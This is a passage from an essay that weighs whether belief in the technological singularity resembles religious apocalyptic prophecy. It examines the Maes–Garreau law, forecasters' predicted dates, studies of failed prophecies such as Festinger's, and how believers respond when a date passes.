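Members' own testimony about the comparison is mixed. TaxProf Blog's *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026) carries an essay by Avital Balwit of Anthropic, who prays without being sure that anyone is listening. Balwit sees no tension between searching for God and working at Anthropic, and says the work made the search urgent. But when an interviewer asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually answered "Yes", according to Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) repeats an OpenAI researcher's remark that some developers expect AGI to cause "literally, a rapture".

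Clark, who works in AI, told bankers in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. He had earlier written that much of the excitement about AGI may be "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture", according to Christianity Today.

Even if Clark was right about the impulses, concluding from them that AGI is not coming would be a genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim false because of its origin. Isaac Newton spent years studying the Book of Revelation and calculated that the world would not end before 2060. Engineers trust his laws of motion because they work, though the laws may owe something to his faith in an orderly creation.

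Sam Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, comes close to this mistake. Musk had told The Guardian, "Money won't matter in 2036." Kahn first considered this as an economic forecast, then decided it was instead a religious vision of the lion lying down with the lamb. It may be both, since we can check in 2036 whether shops still take money, and calling the prediction religious doesn't make it less likely to come true. Kahn's better point is that Musk gives no particular reason to expect it.

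The origin of a belief does matter when someone cites the believers as evidence, as in "So many clever people expect it." Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a singularity by some date at 20%. If 30% of engineers would expect it in a world where it was coming and 10% in a world where it wasn't, then meeting an engineer who expects it should raise the outsider's estimate to 43%. But if a longing for immortality made many engineers believe regardless, so that the figures were 40% and 35%, the same meeting should raise the estimate only to 22%.

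Religious longing is thus a reason to give a believer's testimony less weight, but it doesn't weaken measurements or proofs. It is also a reason to check the believer's judgement calls, such as which technologies Kurzweil put on his chart. Testimony from critics who would be embarrassed to agree with a cult also deserves less weight.

### Do the dates fall just before death?

If people choose a date for the singularity in the hope that it will save them, they should place it shortly before they expect to die. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. He defined the Maes–Garreau point as the latest date on which a prediction can come true within the predictor's lifetime.

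Maes collected predictions of mind uploading for a talk in 1993. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, each date fell at about the time the predictor would turn 70. But Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data, so nobody can check this. Kelly made a new list of singularity predictions. By his count, only about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100. Under that assumption, a 40-year-old's prediction counts if it falls anywhere in the next sixty years, so the list is very weak evidence that predictions cluster just before death.

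The law does make a precise claim. If a person expects to die at age L and is now aged a, the predicted wait should be a little under

L − a years

If L is 80, the law implies that a 30-year-old will predict a wait of almost 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of almost 20. If people instead favour the same wait at every age, the law is false, even though the predictions of many 55- or 60-year-olds will seem to fit it.

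Some well-known forecasts from earlier decades show the difficulty.

| Predictor | Born | Date given | Age in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1916 | By 2000 | 84 |
| Vinge | 1944 | 2005–2030 | 61–86 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for the singularity | 81 and 97 |
| Bostrom | 1973 | By about 2033 | 60 |
| Yudkowsky, in 2002 | 1979 | 2005–2020 | 26–41 |

Kurzweil's date of 2029 fits the law quite well, but his date of 2045 fits only if medicine keeps him alive for longer than usual, as he expects. Yudkowsky did not need to predict an early date to expect to live to see the singularity. Vinge died in March 2024, aged 79, six years before the end of his predicted range.

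Five famous people are too few to settle the matter. In 2012 Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher who later organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, examined 257 statements about the future of AI. They could extract a date for human-level AI from 95. They estimated the predictors' life expectancies and found that the dates did not cluster just before the predictors' expected deaths. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation in the same data between a predictor's age and the predicted wait. If the law held, the correlation would be strongly negative.

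The predictions did show a different pattern. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of who made them or in which decade. Such a date is near enough to attract attention and far enough away that few people will remember to check it. The collection was not a random sample, and converting vague statements into single dates took judgement. It is still much better evidence than Kelly's list, and it suggests that fear of death does not determine most of the dates, though it may well determine a few.

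### What believers do after a failed date

Critics often say that failed prophecies only make believers more fervent. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Her followers expected a flying saucer to rescue them. Observers joined the group under false pretences and took notes.

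In the book's account, no saucer came, and before dawn Martin received a message that the group's faith had saved the world. Members who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. People who have given up jobs and possessions for a prophecy can't easily admit that it failed. Instead, they reduce the discomfort by persuading others, because each convert makes the belief seem truer.

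In 2025 the researcher Thomas Kelly published a different account, drawing on Festinger's newly opened papers. He found that members had sought converts before the predicted date, but that afterwards they stopped recruiting, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. He also found that the observers had interfered by inventing psychic messages, and that Henry Riecken, who co-wrote the book, had posed as a spiritual authority and later said that he had precipitated the climax. If Kelly is right, the case shows nearly the opposite of what students have long been taught.

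Cole-Turner describes a less dramatic response among the first Christians, who expected the dead to rise within a few decades. As generations passed, Christians kept their faith but changed what they said about when the dead would rise. In his view, confidence in a specific claim weakens when its date passes, but the broader belief may survive.

The singularity forums show this and other responses. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt revised their forecasts in public. Tadasuke, on FutureTimeline, abandoned the idea of acceleration altogether. Torres left the movement over its values rather than a missed date, and became one of its leading critics.

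Yudkowsky went from wanting a singularity as soon as possible to warning that it would probably kill everyone. Dissonance theory would hardly predict this of someone protecting an investment. But he began to change his mind before his target year of 2005 arrived, because of an argument about what a superintelligence would want, and he never stopped expecting one.

Kurzweil is the closest match to Festinger's believers. He graded his own predictions for 2009 far more generously than the volunteers did. Throughout the period he has kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, and neither date has arrived yet.

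These records are biased because someone who quietly stops believing usually stops posting. The archives therefore contain posts from the people who stayed and the few who announced that they were leaving. The believers' dates were also all less exact than Martin's date for the flood. A range of fifteen or twenty-five years takes a long time to pass, and by then its author has often published another.

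A second test of conviction is whether people act on their beliefs. Ball (2026), in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity*, says that no one who forecasts doom from AI has changed their life. He offers no data, and there are counterexamples, such as Alice Blair, who left university, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic. An unchanged life may also be reasonable, because someone who sees a 30% chance of catastrophe within ten years still has good reason to save for a pension.

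Hughes was puzzled in 2012 that so few people who feared a machine apocalypse had done more than donate a little money. He expected violence against transhumanists and singularitarians to come from the religious and anarchist fringes, which had guns or a record of bombings. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home. The police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, who had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky as an influence. He faces 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness.

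Andreessen blamed the "apocalypse cult" that day. Yudkowsky and most other safety advocates condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky said that "only law can prevent extinction". The case of one accused man is weak evidence about the thousands who share his fear. But expecting the end of the world has led people in other movements to violence, which gives writers on the subject a reason to choose their words carefully.

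### Feature by feature

The table sets Lindsey's Christianity, as Cole-Turner describes it, beside the range of singularity belief.

| Feature | Lindsey | Singularity believers | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Within about 40 years of 1948 | Usually within a lifetime | Strong |
| Totality | God remakes even the atoms | Kurzweil expects an intelligent universe, More an uneven surge | Strong for Kurzweil only |
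| Salvation | Ageless bodies for the faithful | An end to ageing, or extinction | Strong among the hopeful |
| An elect | Those who accept Christ | Perhaps the rich or well-connected | Weak |
| Agency | God acts | People build the machine and may steer or delay it | Weak until the machine takes over |
| Openness to refutation | Interpreters can reread the prophecy | Some claims have dates and measurements, others have neither | Varies |

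Expecting the Singularity soon is less distinctive than it looks, because many Americans, most of them Christian, also expect the world to change utterly by the middle of the century. Hughes cites a 2010 Pew Research Center survey in which 41% of Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050.

The analogy is weakest when applied to the elect. Lindsey's God saves people because they believe, whereas a cure for ageing would work equally well on patients who had dismissed Kurzweil's predictions for decades, provided they could get it. Moravec did imagine that people who stayed on Earth might perish while uploaded minds spread to the stars, but this would happen because they were slow, not because they doubted. The AI in Roko's basilisk does punish people for failing to help, but most LessWrong members rejected the idea.

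Whether people think they can change the future affects what they are willing to do. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a survey in which people who thought divine forces control the end of the world were less likely to support measures to prevent it. Singularity believers disagree about how much control people have. Hughes observes that most singularitarians he knew thought neither wars nor bans would stop the technology, and anyone who agrees has little reason to campaign for a treaty. Those who think people can still choose have drafted laws, resigned from companies and asked governments for a pause.

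Kevin Kelly now doubts that people could recognise the singularity on the day it arrived. He told Gilman in September 2026 that people see a singularity only in retrospect, as they did with language, and that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before liftoff. Believers who accept this can keep saying "soon" indefinitely, which makes their belief as hard to refute as any prophecy. Many believers, however, have given dates that can be checked. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, so if it has not arrived by January 2030, he will have to explain why.
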